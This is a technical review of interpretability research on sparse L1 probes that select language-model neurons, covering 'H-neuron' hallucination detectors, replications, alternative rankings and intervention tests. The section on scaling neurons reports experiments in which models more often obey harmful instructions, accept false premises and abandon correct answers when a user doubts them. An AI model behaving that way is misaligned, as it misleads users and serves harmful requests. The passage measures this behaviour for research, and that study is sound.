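Here z_j is the neuron's activation, v_j is the vector of weights through which it affects the block's output, and h is the whole output. An activation of 0.5, a weight vector of length 0.8 and an output of length 10 give a contribution of 0.04. The measure ignores the activation's sign.

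Each response gives the probe two training examples: the neurons' average contributions over the answer tokens, and their averages over the other tokens. Only the answer tokens of hallucinated responses get the label 1. Correct answers and all non-answer tokens get 0, to stop the probe from selecting neurons that respond to any factual answer or to ordinary wording. That makes 4,000 examples, a quarter of them positive. (The paper's label formula has the two kinds of answer the wrong way round, but its text describes the labels as here.)

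They then trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty and called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons". The more an H-neuron contributes, the more likely the probe is to classify the answer as a hallucination.

A question that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten is usually hard, so a probe trained on these labels could be detecting obscure subjects or rare names instead of anything that happens when the model makes up an answer. The probe would still be a useful detector, but "hallucination neurons" would be a misleading name for the neurons it selects.

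### Penalty strength and feature scale

Gao and colleagues chose C with a grid search that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. They added the TriviaQA score to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for other purposes. Because this favors neurons that can be suppressed without hurting TriviaQA performance, good performance after suppression is not independent evidence about them. The number of selected neurons is also a compromise between the two scores.

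The paper doesn't report the values of C that the search chose. The guide to the published code, also titled *H-Neurons*, uses C = 1.0 in its example. Neither the paper nor the guide mentions standardizing the contributions, which affects how many neurons the probe keeps and which ones.

At C = 1.0 with 4,000 examples, λ1 is 0.00025. In a block with 10,240 neurons, a typical contribution would be around 0.01 if the neurons' outputs pointed in unrelated directions. A neuron that contributes 0.001 to every hallucinated answer and nothing to any other example would separate the classes perfectly, but its gradient can never reach λ1, so the probe can't select it. If the contributions were standardized, the same penalty would be so weak that the probe could select a great many neurons because of chance differences.

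If the contributions were not standardized, the short lists are partly a result of scale, and the probe left out neurons with smaller contributions no matter how informative they were.

### Detection in six models

To test the probes, the researchers sampled one answer to each question and used only the answer tokens. Besides TriviaQA, they used general questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about invented entities, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. For comparison, they trained probes on the same number of random neurons. Each cell shows the accuracy of the H-neuron probe, followed by that of the random-neuron probe.

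| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7% | 71.5 / 56.1% | 75.5 / 59.4% | 91.1 / 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1% | 71.3 / 56.8% | 69.5 / 52.8% | 86.6 / 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0% | 70.7 / 59.7% | 71.0 / 56.0% | 71.9 / 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2% | 68.6 / 58.5% | 72.0 / 61.8% | 95.9 / 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1% | 63.3 / 53.0% | 66.0 / 52.9% | 43.1 / 50.6% |
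| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4% | 67.2 / 58.9% | 74.3 / 66.9% | 96.7 / 69.6% |

The H-neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. They led by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 points on the other two sets of real questions, which the probes had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the selected neurons predict wrong answers to factual questions in general.

The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the H-neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. The paper nevertheless describes the advantage as consistent across all models and settings. The invented entities may also test something different, because the faithful response is presumably to say that the entity is unknown, and a refusal is easy to tell from an answer. Even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

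Comparing H-neurons with the same number of random neurons is a weak test when the list is short. There are about 35 H-neurons in Gemma-3-4B (0.10 per 1,000 of its 348,160 neurons) and about 9 in Llama-3.1-8B. So few random neurons carry little information about almost anything, so outperforming them by a wide margin doesn't show that the information is rare. According to the *H-Neurons* code guide, an L2 probe, which uses all the neurons, is typically 1 to 3% more accurate than the L1 probe. The short lists therefore capture most of what a linear probe can extract, though other neurons may hold the same information.

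### Scaling the neurons, and a test on base models

To find out what the H-neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model generated text. They hypothesized that a model makes up answers because it complies too readily with the user, so they measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise, following misleading context, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions. They didn't measure hallucinations on ordinary questions.

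Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, compliance rose over the whole range by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Some curves didn't rise steadily. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the rate of giving up correct answers rose and then fell.

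The scaling experiment has no random-neuron control, although the detection test does. Tripling the activations of any neurons might damage a model, and a damaged model could well abandon more correct answers. Damage is a less plausible explanation for the misleading-context results, because complying there means picking the answer that the context supports, which takes some competence. The scaling results are suggestive, but they don't show that H-neurons affect compliance more than other neurons would.

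The researchers also applied the same probes, without retraining, to the base models from which the six chat models were fine-tuned. The probes' AUROC was above 0.5, the score for random guessing, for every base model on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models. Fine-tuning also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons.

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons emerge during pretraining. Their results do show that the predictive signal exists before fine-tuning. But most neurons in a chat model are nearly unchanged from its base model, so a probe on other predictive neurons might transfer just as well.

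### Five diagnostic tests

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version with the same number of neurons. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, again keeping only those with ten right or ten wrong answers. They fixed C at 1.0 and counted every neuron with a positive or negative weight. They counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas the original study excluded them.

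| Model | Questions | Neurons kept | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 71.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 62.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 65.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 88.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 53.2% |

Detection clearly replicated on TriviaQA and BioASQ, and more weakly on NQ-Open. The paper also reports exceeding the original gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but it compares unlike quantities. Its gaps are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original ones are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. (It attributes the original figures to a different model family, but they match the results for Gemma-3-4B.)

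Cavus and colleagues then asked whether the selected neurons are the particular ones responsible. They propose five tests:

1. Does each selected neuron have a close correlate among the neurons that the probe left out?
2. Does the probe select the same neurons again when it is trained on resampled data?
3. Do the selected neurons also rank at the top under an L2 penalty?
4. Does changing them have more effect than changing random neurons from the same layers?
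5. Do other datasets and models lead to the same neurons?

These are the results of the first three tests in Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected 10 neurons.

| Test | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons correlated above 0.7 with one left out | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between resampled fits | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
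| Share also among the top L2-ranked neurons | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

None of the nine results meets the threshold, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the L1 probe selected representatives from groups of correlated neurons. L1 penalties tend to do this, but the three tests are not equally convincing.

The correlations are the strongest evidence. Ordinary sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because among 348,160 independent, normally distributed neurons, the largest correlation with a given neuron over 2,000 examples would be about 0.11. Noise could produce a correlation of 0.7 if a few extreme activations dominate the data or if the filter left very few examples. The paper doesn't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a close correlate. If most do, the test shows more about feed-forward neurons in general than about H-neurons.

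The overlap threshold is strict for such short lists. Two lists of four neurons that differ in a single neuron have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6, which counts as a failure. Each resample also contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The lists do change, but an overlap of 0.45 is less concerning for lists of four neurons than for lists of a hundred.

The L1 and L2 rankings disagree partly because of the penalties themselves, since L2 can push a whole group of correlated neurons down the ranking. Without an elastic net for comparison, the third test therefore mostly confirms the first. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are empirical guidelines, not principled limits.

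### Different neurons, similar detection

A detector needs neurons that carry enough information, but locating a behavior in particular neurons also requires that other neurons couldn't replace them. The fifth test separates these claims most clearly. In Gemma, the TriviaQA list shared four neurons with the BioASQ list and one with the NQ-Open list, while the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none.

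Yet every probe worked on every dataset to some degree. The table gives the AUROC for each combination in Gemma:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open probe reached 0.809 on BioASQ although it shared no neurons with the BioASQ probe. So two separate sets of neurons can detect wrong answers to the same questions, and neither can be the only place the signal is found.

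The BioASQ probe did much better on its own questions than on those from other datasets. It may have learned something specific to BioASQ, such as which types of question Gemma gets wrong. Small differences in the table mean little, because the NQ-Open probe scored 0.628 on its own questions in one run and 0.702 in another.

Cavus and colleagues also highlight a few neurons that recur. Three appear in both Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list, and one of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, is also in Gemma's BioASQ list. Random lists would almost never share a neuron, so the recurrence isn't an accident. But if the contributions were on their raw scale, neurons with large and variable contributions would be more likely to be selected in every fit, which might explain the recurrence.

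#### When transfer fails

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested L1 probes on six much more varied domains: trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgments and security flaws in code. They trained the probes on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, choosing C by cross-validation. Average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain a probe was trained on but only 0.563 on other domains. Some probes did worse than chance (0.5) on a new domain. In one model, the code probe scored 0.210 on moral judgments.

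The paper's explanation is that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. That is possible, but only the trivia task asks for free-form answers. The others are classification or multiple choice, and the study counts any wrong choice as a hallucination. If a model tends to answer "vulnerable" to every piece of code, a probe can predict its errors by recognizing safe code, and there is no reason that should help the probe predict errors in moral judgments. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples. The results agree with those of Cavus and colleagues if the probes transfer between similar factual questions but not between tasks where "wrong" means different things.

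Vaddi and Vaddi also retrained each probe with five random seeds. The selected sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467, close to the lower figures from the resampling test in Gemma. They describe this as moderate agreement that confirms a genuine signal. This overlap rules out purely random selection, but it means that two lists of equal length share about 64% of their neurons.

#### Random neurons catch up

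If many neurons carry the signal, probes on large random sets of neurons should detect hallucinations too. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable but Not Controllable* with about 21,000 medical questions and four models. They ranked the neurons in each model's best layer by how well each one alone separates wrong answers from right ones. Probes on the top-ranked neurons beat probes on random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50 neurons, and the two performed equally well by about 300.

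The questions came from four datasets with very different error rates, so a probe can score well just by recognizing the dataset. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of one set of exam questions wrong but only 5% of one set of research questions. These results therefore may not mean that the signal is everywhere. The first column below shows the AUROC of a hypothetical detector that knows only which dataset a question came from, calculated from the published counts.

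| Model | Dataset alone | 500 random neurons | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probes predict barely better than the dataset alone. Llama's probes do far better than the dataset alone, and they also work within single datasets, with an AUROC of 0.859 on one set of exam questions and 0.785 on the other. Since 500 random neurons match the best probe in Llama, the signal there does seem to be spread widely.

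Results from the same model give some support to the suspicion that these probes detect hard questions. A probe that read Llama's activations on the prompt alone scored 0.843, nearly as high as the best probe.

In their medical study, Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted L1 probes, which kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer, whereas those of Cavus and colleagues had kept 2 to 9 from a whole network. The medical study standardized the features for its main probes and had about ten times as many questions, and both differences weaken the penalty at a given C. Vankadaru and colleagues treat the number of nonzero weights as an estimate of how many neurons are needed, but their results contradict this. In Llama, the 3,046 neurons that L1 selected scored 0.854, slightly less than 500 random ones.

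The list also depends on how the researchers measure neuron activity. When they ranked neurons by CETT instead of by the output of each neuron's activation function, AUROC changed by less than 0.01, but the two top-50 lists had only one to four neurons in common.

### Does suppressing the neurons reduce errors?

Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine H-neurons in Gemma, which should make answers more accurate if those neurons cause hallucinations. Accuracy on TriviaQA instead fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered it slightly, to 49.0%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop of 1.4 points, which is more than half the drop from suppressing the H-neurons.

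In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while the random control raised it to 50.4%. The random control changed accuracy more than suppressing the selected neurons did, which suggests that differences of one or two points are within the noise of this experiment.

Cavus and colleagues write that the effects are statistically significant and go beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares suppression with no intervention, not with the random neurons. They also present the result as confirming the original causal claim, but that claim was about compliance, which they didn't measure. Their list may also include neurons with negative weights, whose activity is a sign of correct answers. Suppressing those could reduce accuracy even if the other neurons promote hallucination.

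Two other studies found no clear effect on accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by less than one percentage point in every condition. Vankadaru and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and dataset, and steering with selected neurons had no significant advantage over controls in any of them. Some of these comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test set, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Each intervention also changed only one layer.

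The most favorable evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used an elastic net to find neurons that predict errors in five parts of a citation. It kept 30 to 224 neurons with positive weights for each part, and none when they shuffled the labels, so the lists were not just noise. They then suppressed the neurons in each list while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote new references. The table shows how often the corresponding part was correct.

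| Part of the citation | No change | Its own neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and author names improved by about 6 points, but years and venues got worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the title figures have a standard error of about 4 points. The large drop with random neurons is also odd, because there were at most 224 of them out of 1.77 million neurons, and random controls in the study by Vaddi and Vaddi had almost no effect. Results may vary a lot each time the model generates a new list of references.

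Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but the experiment had no random control for amplification. The same intervention reduced correct author names to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so it seems to have damaged the model's recall of references in general.

None of the four follow-up studies repeated the compliance measurements, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that H-neurons make a model more compliant. Repeating the scaling with random neurons whose contributions are as large as the H-neurons' would test the claim directly.

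## Do penalized probes pick better neurons than other methods, and does the network use them?

Most of the studies so far compared selected neurons with random ones. A harder test is to compare them with the same number of neurons chosen by another method. The simplest such method uses no probe and ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. If it works as well as an L1 probe, the penalty adds little.

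### L1 selection against simpler methods

Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison on feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used more than 100 properties of text, such as the language of a document or the part of speech of a word. Each method selected k neurons from a layer, and the researchers trained a new logistic regression on those neurons alone. The table gives F1 on held-out text, which is high only if the classifier finds most positive examples with few false alarms. The scores are averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each.

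| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference in class averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best set of k | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

The L1 probe does worst of the four real methods at k = 1 and best at k = 8, but it is always within 2 points of the difference in class averages. It took about 8 seconds per run, compared with 0.3 seconds for that simpler method. The search in the last row can prove that it has found the best set of neurons for its objective, but it often reached its one-minute limit before doing so.

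An example with three standardized neurons shows why L1 improves as k grows. Neuron 1 contains the label plus noise with twice the label's standard deviation, and neuron 2 contains only that noise. Neuron 3 has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and is otherwise unrelated to the first two. An unpenalized linear probe gives them weights of 2.24, −2.00 and 0, because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 in these proportions recovers the label exactly. A very weak penalty barely changes these weights. The table shows how much of the label's variance the chosen neurons explain after a refit.

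| k | Chosen by difference in class averages | Chosen by weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neuron 3: 36% | neuron 1: 20% |
| 2 | neurons 3 and 1: 45% | neurons 1 and 2: 100% |

A neuron's weight measures what it adds to all the other neurons in the probe. Neuron 1 is a poor choice without neuron 2, and neuron 2 alone is useless. Ranking by weight therefore works well only when k is large enough to include the neurons that make each other useful. The L1 probe also has an advantage at larger k when some neurons are near-duplicates, because ranking by the difference in class averages puts them next to each other.

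To save time, however, Gurnee and colleagues trained the L1 probes only on the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest differences in class averages. In the largest model, that left out 15,360 of the 16,384 neurons in each layer. The filter would have removed a neuron like neuron 2 before the L1 probe could use it, but it also removed thousands of neurons that L1 might have selected by chance. The results show that L1 can improve a list that a simpler method has already shortened, but they don't test L1 on its own.

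The researchers recommend the difference in class averages for fast experiments. For testing many values of k, they recommend training an elastic-net probe, keeping the neurons with the largest weights, and repeating with a smaller k each time. They didn't include this second method in the table.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to test every selection. Other studies often judged a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. That accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the choice of neurons, so it can be high for badly chosen neurons or low for good ones. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) separated the two effects by pairing each ranking with two different classifiers.

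They worked mainly with multilingual BERT and tested 13 grammatical attributes, such as number, gender and tense, in nine languages. They took activations from layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. A neuron is one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output. They compared three rankings:

- The elastic-net ranking is a variant of linguistic correlation analysis. It orders neurons by their average absolute weight across all the labels.
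- The Gaussian ranking comes from a classifier that models the activations for each label as a normal distribution. It starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the classifier.
- The class-means ranking, which the researchers call Probeless, adds up the differences between a neuron's average activations over every pair of labels.

They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for seven in total. They then trained a linear classifier and a Gaussian classifier on the top k neurons in each ranking, for k up to 150.

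In almost half of the 156 combinations, all three rankings beat random order, and random order beat all the reversed rankings, as expected. In the rest, one classifier did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the other did with its own top neurons. The better classifier was the Gaussian one in some of these combinations and the linear one in others. Judging the rankings by these accuracies would therefore sometimes favor a reversed ranking.

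The Gaussian classifier's advantage seems to come partly from memorizing words. It had lower selectivity than the linear classifier in control tasks with random labels. It did unusually well on most of the part-of-speech combinations, and many parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, contain only a few common words. It failed where few informative neurons had normally distributed activations, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common label.

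#### Better with a rival's ranking

Rankings are easier to compare when the classifier stays the same. With 10 neurons, the linear classifier did significantly better using the Gaussian ranking than using the elastic-net ranking, which comes from the classifier's own weights, but with 50 or 150 neurons it did better using the elastic-net ranking. The class-means ranking usually did worse than both.

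Antverg and Belinkov give two reasons why the Gaussian ranking gets worse as k grows. It adds one neuron at a time and never removes one, so it can miss sets of neurons that only work well together. It also ranks informative neurons too low if their activations aren't normally distributed, because the classifier models them badly and adding them improves it little.

Neither reason explains why the elastic-net ranking does badly at first, but the three-neuron example suggests an answer. The elastic-net weights come from a probe that can use all 768 neurons, so the top ten may depend on lower-ranked ones. The Gaussian method chooses its first ten by how well they work without the rest. In the example, a one-at-a-time search would choose neuron 3 and then neuron 1, so it would do better at k = 1 and worse at k = 2.

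The choice of ranking method should depend on how many neurons are needed. An elastic-net probe trained on a whole layer is a poor way to find the best five neurons, even if its top hundred are excellent.

### Scoring rankings by agreement

Fan and colleagues score each ranking by how well its top neurons agree with those from other methods, instead of using a classifier. They assume that neurons found by many methods are more likely to be informative. Their benchmark covers six methods and three models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R). Neurons are again coordinates of a layer's output, and each method ranks the neurons in one layer at a time.

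The benchmark gives each method two scores. The first is the average Jaccard overlap between the method's top neurons and those of each other method. The second, NeuronVote, combines the other methods' rankings into one list, giving more points to higher-ranked neurons, and measures the overlap between that list and the method's own.

Suppose a method selects neurons A, B and C, and two other methods rank A, B, D and A, E, F. Its overlaps with them are 2/4 and 1/5, which average 0.35. For NeuronVote, each of the other two rankings gives 3 points to its first neuron, 2 to its second and 1 to its third. A gets 6 points, B and E get 2 each, and D and F get 1 each. The combined top three are A, B and E, so the first method's NeuronVote score is 2/4, or 0.5.

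The table shows results for parts of speech in BERT. The last column gives the average accuracy of unpenalized classifiers trained on each method's top 30 neurons, where the study reports it. IoU (intersection over union) measures the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words with the label.

| Ranking | Average overlap | NeuronVote | Accuracy with 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
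| Class means | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.92 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 | – |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.93 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | – |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.81 |

The class-means ranking agreed best with the others overall, followed by the elastic net and the lasso. In one comparison, the class-means ranking shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the elastic net and 55% with the lasso. The two sparse probes agreed less with the other methods in the last layer. In BERT, the elastic net's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while the class-means score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, ridge scored higher than both sparse probes. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in these layers are highly correlated, which would favor ridge.

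#### Does agreement measure correctness?

The agreement scores show that the top neurons aren't just a product of one method, but agreement is weak evidence that a ranking is correct. The ridge neurons predicted parts of speech best, yet ridge had one of the lower agreement scores. Fan and colleagues discount the accuracy result because a classifier may favor neurons that a similar classifier selected. That objection is fair, but the Gaussian ranking shows a similar mismatch. It was the best for small sets of neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's study and has the worst agreement score here, although the models and labels differ.

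The methods that agree are also less independent than they look. A strongly penalized probe starts with the neurons whose class averages differ most, and the class-means method ranks those same neurons highest. If the activations aren't standardized, both methods also favor neurons whose activations vary a lot.

Some evidence suggests that scale contributes to the agreement. Fan and colleagues also tested a version of the class-means method that divides each difference by the neuron's range of activation. Its NeuronVote score was lower than the plain version's in all nine combinations of model and layer that they highlight. In RoBERTa's last layer, it scored 0.328, compared with 0.580. Dividing by the range could lower the score by removing a bias toward large activations that the other methods share, but it may also make the ranking worse for other reasons.

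The scores also depend on which methods vote. With the lasso as the only voter, the elastic net scored 0.516 and class means 0.449. With ridge, IoU or the Gaussian method as the only voter, class means won. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby", and that a new method would score badly if it found an entirely different set of neurons. They propose adding more varied methods, but when several different sets predict a property equally well, the set that the most methods choose would still get the highest score.

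### One-neuron scores and L1 on the same BERT activations

Blicharz and Grunwald compared L1 selection with a method that scores each neuron individually by how well it separates machine-written from human text. The two selections had Jaccard overlaps of 0.05 to 0.19, and the researchers describe them as largely non-overlapping. But Jaccard overlap is misleading when one list is much longer than the other. For GPT-4, L1 kept 74 neurons and the individual scoring method kept 491, so the overlap couldn't exceed 74/491, or 0.15, even if the longer list contained every L1 neuron. The last column below gives the number of shared neurons, estimated from the published averages.

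| Text generator | L1 neurons | One-neuron method | Jaccard overlap | L1 neurons also in the other list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.127 | about 64 (86%) |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.096 | about 15 (18%) |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.054 | about 43 (71%) |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.148 | about 38 (66%) |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.139 | about 45 (71%) |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.185 | about 17 (24%) |

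For four of the six generators, most of the L1 neurons are also strong predictors by themselves. L1 mainly shortened the longer list of such neurons, as expected when many informative neurons are redundant. The methods disagree for GPT-2 and Cohere, where most of the L1 neurons fall short of the one-neuron cutoff and so must be useful mainly in combination with others.

Blicharz and Grunwald also compared the neurons selected by L1 and by the one-neuron method by replacing activations with their averages. L1 had a smaller loss of accuracy in four cases, which they count in its favor. According to the table caption, they averaged out every neuron except the selected ones, which would justify that reading. But the L1 losses are identical to those in their main experiment, where they averaged out the selected neurons themselves. A small loss therefore means that the probe can do without those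 neurons, which is no reason to prefer them. For Cohere, averaging out 72 L1 neurons lowered accuracy by 1.06 percentage points, and averaging out 38 neurons from the one-neuron method lowered it by 0.28. They count this as a win for the one-neuron method, but it shows that the probe relied more on the L1 set.

### Information that the network uses

A network can contain information that it never uses. To find out whether it uses a set of neurons, a researcher has to change the neurons' activations and look for a specific effect on the output. The hallucination studies tried this, with mostly weak results.

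#### Changing a word's grammar

Antverg and Belinkov tested their three rankings this way in English, Spanish and French. Multilingual BERT predicts a word at every position and normally reproduces the input sentence when no words are masked. They changed the top k neurons in one layer at each word with the attribute, then ran the remaining layers.

Zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually did not increase errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation rather than a different form of the same word. The order of the neurons made no clear difference, and a reversed ranking sometimes worked better. This is weak evidence against the rankings, because a model that only has to reproduce a visible word can probably do so from many different neurons.

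The researchers then tried shifting each neuron toward its average for a different label:

new activation = old activation + α·(average for the new label − average for the old label)

The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the last. Changing a verb from present to past tense, for example, meant moving its activations from the present-tense averages toward the past-tense averages and beyond.

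They measured the share of predictions in which the model kept the base word but changed the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "prepared" does not. They recorded this share at the point where changing more neurons stopped increasing it much. The table averages their published results over eight language-attribute pairs and three layers. Each cell gives the share of successful changes, then the number of neurons changed.

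| Model | Elastic net | Gaussian | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21%, 93 neurons | 16%, 91 | 25%, 59 |
| XLM-R | 20%, 79 | 9%, 90 | 20%, 51 |
| Single-language models | 36%, 51 | 32%, 52 | 36%, 33 |

In multilingual BERT, the class-means ranking had the highest share in 19 of the 24 cases and usually needed fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons that the model uses, even though it did worse than the other rankings at choosing neurons for classifiers. The class-means ranking also caused more unwanted changes. For Spanish gender in layer 2, changing 50 neurons produced the intended kind of error in 37% of predictions, but the total error rate was 49%. When the same neurons were zeroed, the corresponding rates were 0% and 1%.

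However, the comparison favors the class-means ranking, because the experiment shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and the ranking orders neurons by that same difference. With a multiplier of 8, neurons with differences of 0.5 and 0.1 move by 4.0 and 0.8. For any k, the class-means ranking therefore selects the neurons that move most, while the elastic net may select informative neurons that barely move. A fairer test would apply the same total shift to each ranking's neurons. In XLM-R, the elastic net matched the class-means ranking on average despite this disadvantage.

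The experiment gives better evidence that multilingual BERT can respond to changes in the ranked neurons. Random rankings sometimes raised the error rate a little, and reversed rankings had no effect. But the researchers used multipliers of up to 8 because smaller values changed fewer words, and a multiplier of 1 would move a neuron by the full difference between two labels. Activations that far from normal may affect the output in ways that ordinary ones don't.

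They also found that class-means lists for different languages share many neurons. The top 100 neurons for number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, while chance would give about 13. This could mean that the languages share neurons for number. But in XLM-R, even lists for different attributes usually overlapped more than expected by chance, which might happen if a few neurons with large activations appear in every list.

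#### Single neurons and steering

Gurnee and colleagues tested single neurons that fire in particular contexts, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text in that context but hardly affected its predictions on other text. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The models use these neurons, but the largest depends much less on any single one.

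Removing neurons that predict facts about people, such as gender or occupation, had very little effect. Gurnee and colleagues think that earlier parts of the model may already have computed the fact, or that other neurons can replace the missing one.

Some newer work on editing models finds neurons without L1. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* also shifts activations by a difference in class averages, but selects neurons with boosted trees. For each layer, the researchers train a sequence of small decision trees to tell positive from negative words, then change only the neurons that appear in the trees. They write that L1 probes typically keep more neurons, but this depends on the penalty. A more solid advantage of trees is that their selection depends much less on scale, because rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't affect which splits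 are available.

### Patching activations for a frozen probe

Blicharz and Grunwald tested the neurons that predict machine-written text by changing their activations in two ways. In the patching test, they took a human text and a machine-written text from the same domain, such as news, and copied the selected neurons' activations from the machine-written text to the human one. They then checked whether a fixed L2 probe, trained on all 9,216 neurons, changed its prediction from human to machine. They also patched in the opposite direction. In the second test, they replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages and measured how much accuracy fell.

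The table shows the percentage of predictions that flipped after patching the selected neurons, followed by the percentage for random sets of the same size. The last column gives the accuracy lost from averaging out the selected neurons.

| Text generator | Human to machine | Machine to human | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23 / 0.08% | 0.65 / 0.07% | 0.03 points |
| GPT-2 | 3.13 / 0.32% | 2.41 / 0.33% | 0.11 |
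| MPT | 1.52 / 0.14% | 1.36 / 0.17% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73 / 0.12% | 1.35 / 0.14% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07 / 0.11% | 0.92 / 0.08% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15 / 0.79% | 5.74 / 0.77% | 1.06 |

Copying the selected neurons' activations from machine-written text flipped 10 to 16 times as many predictions as doing the same with random sets of neurons. Copying in the opposite direction flipped 7 to 12 times as many. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their average had a sizeable effect only for Cohere.

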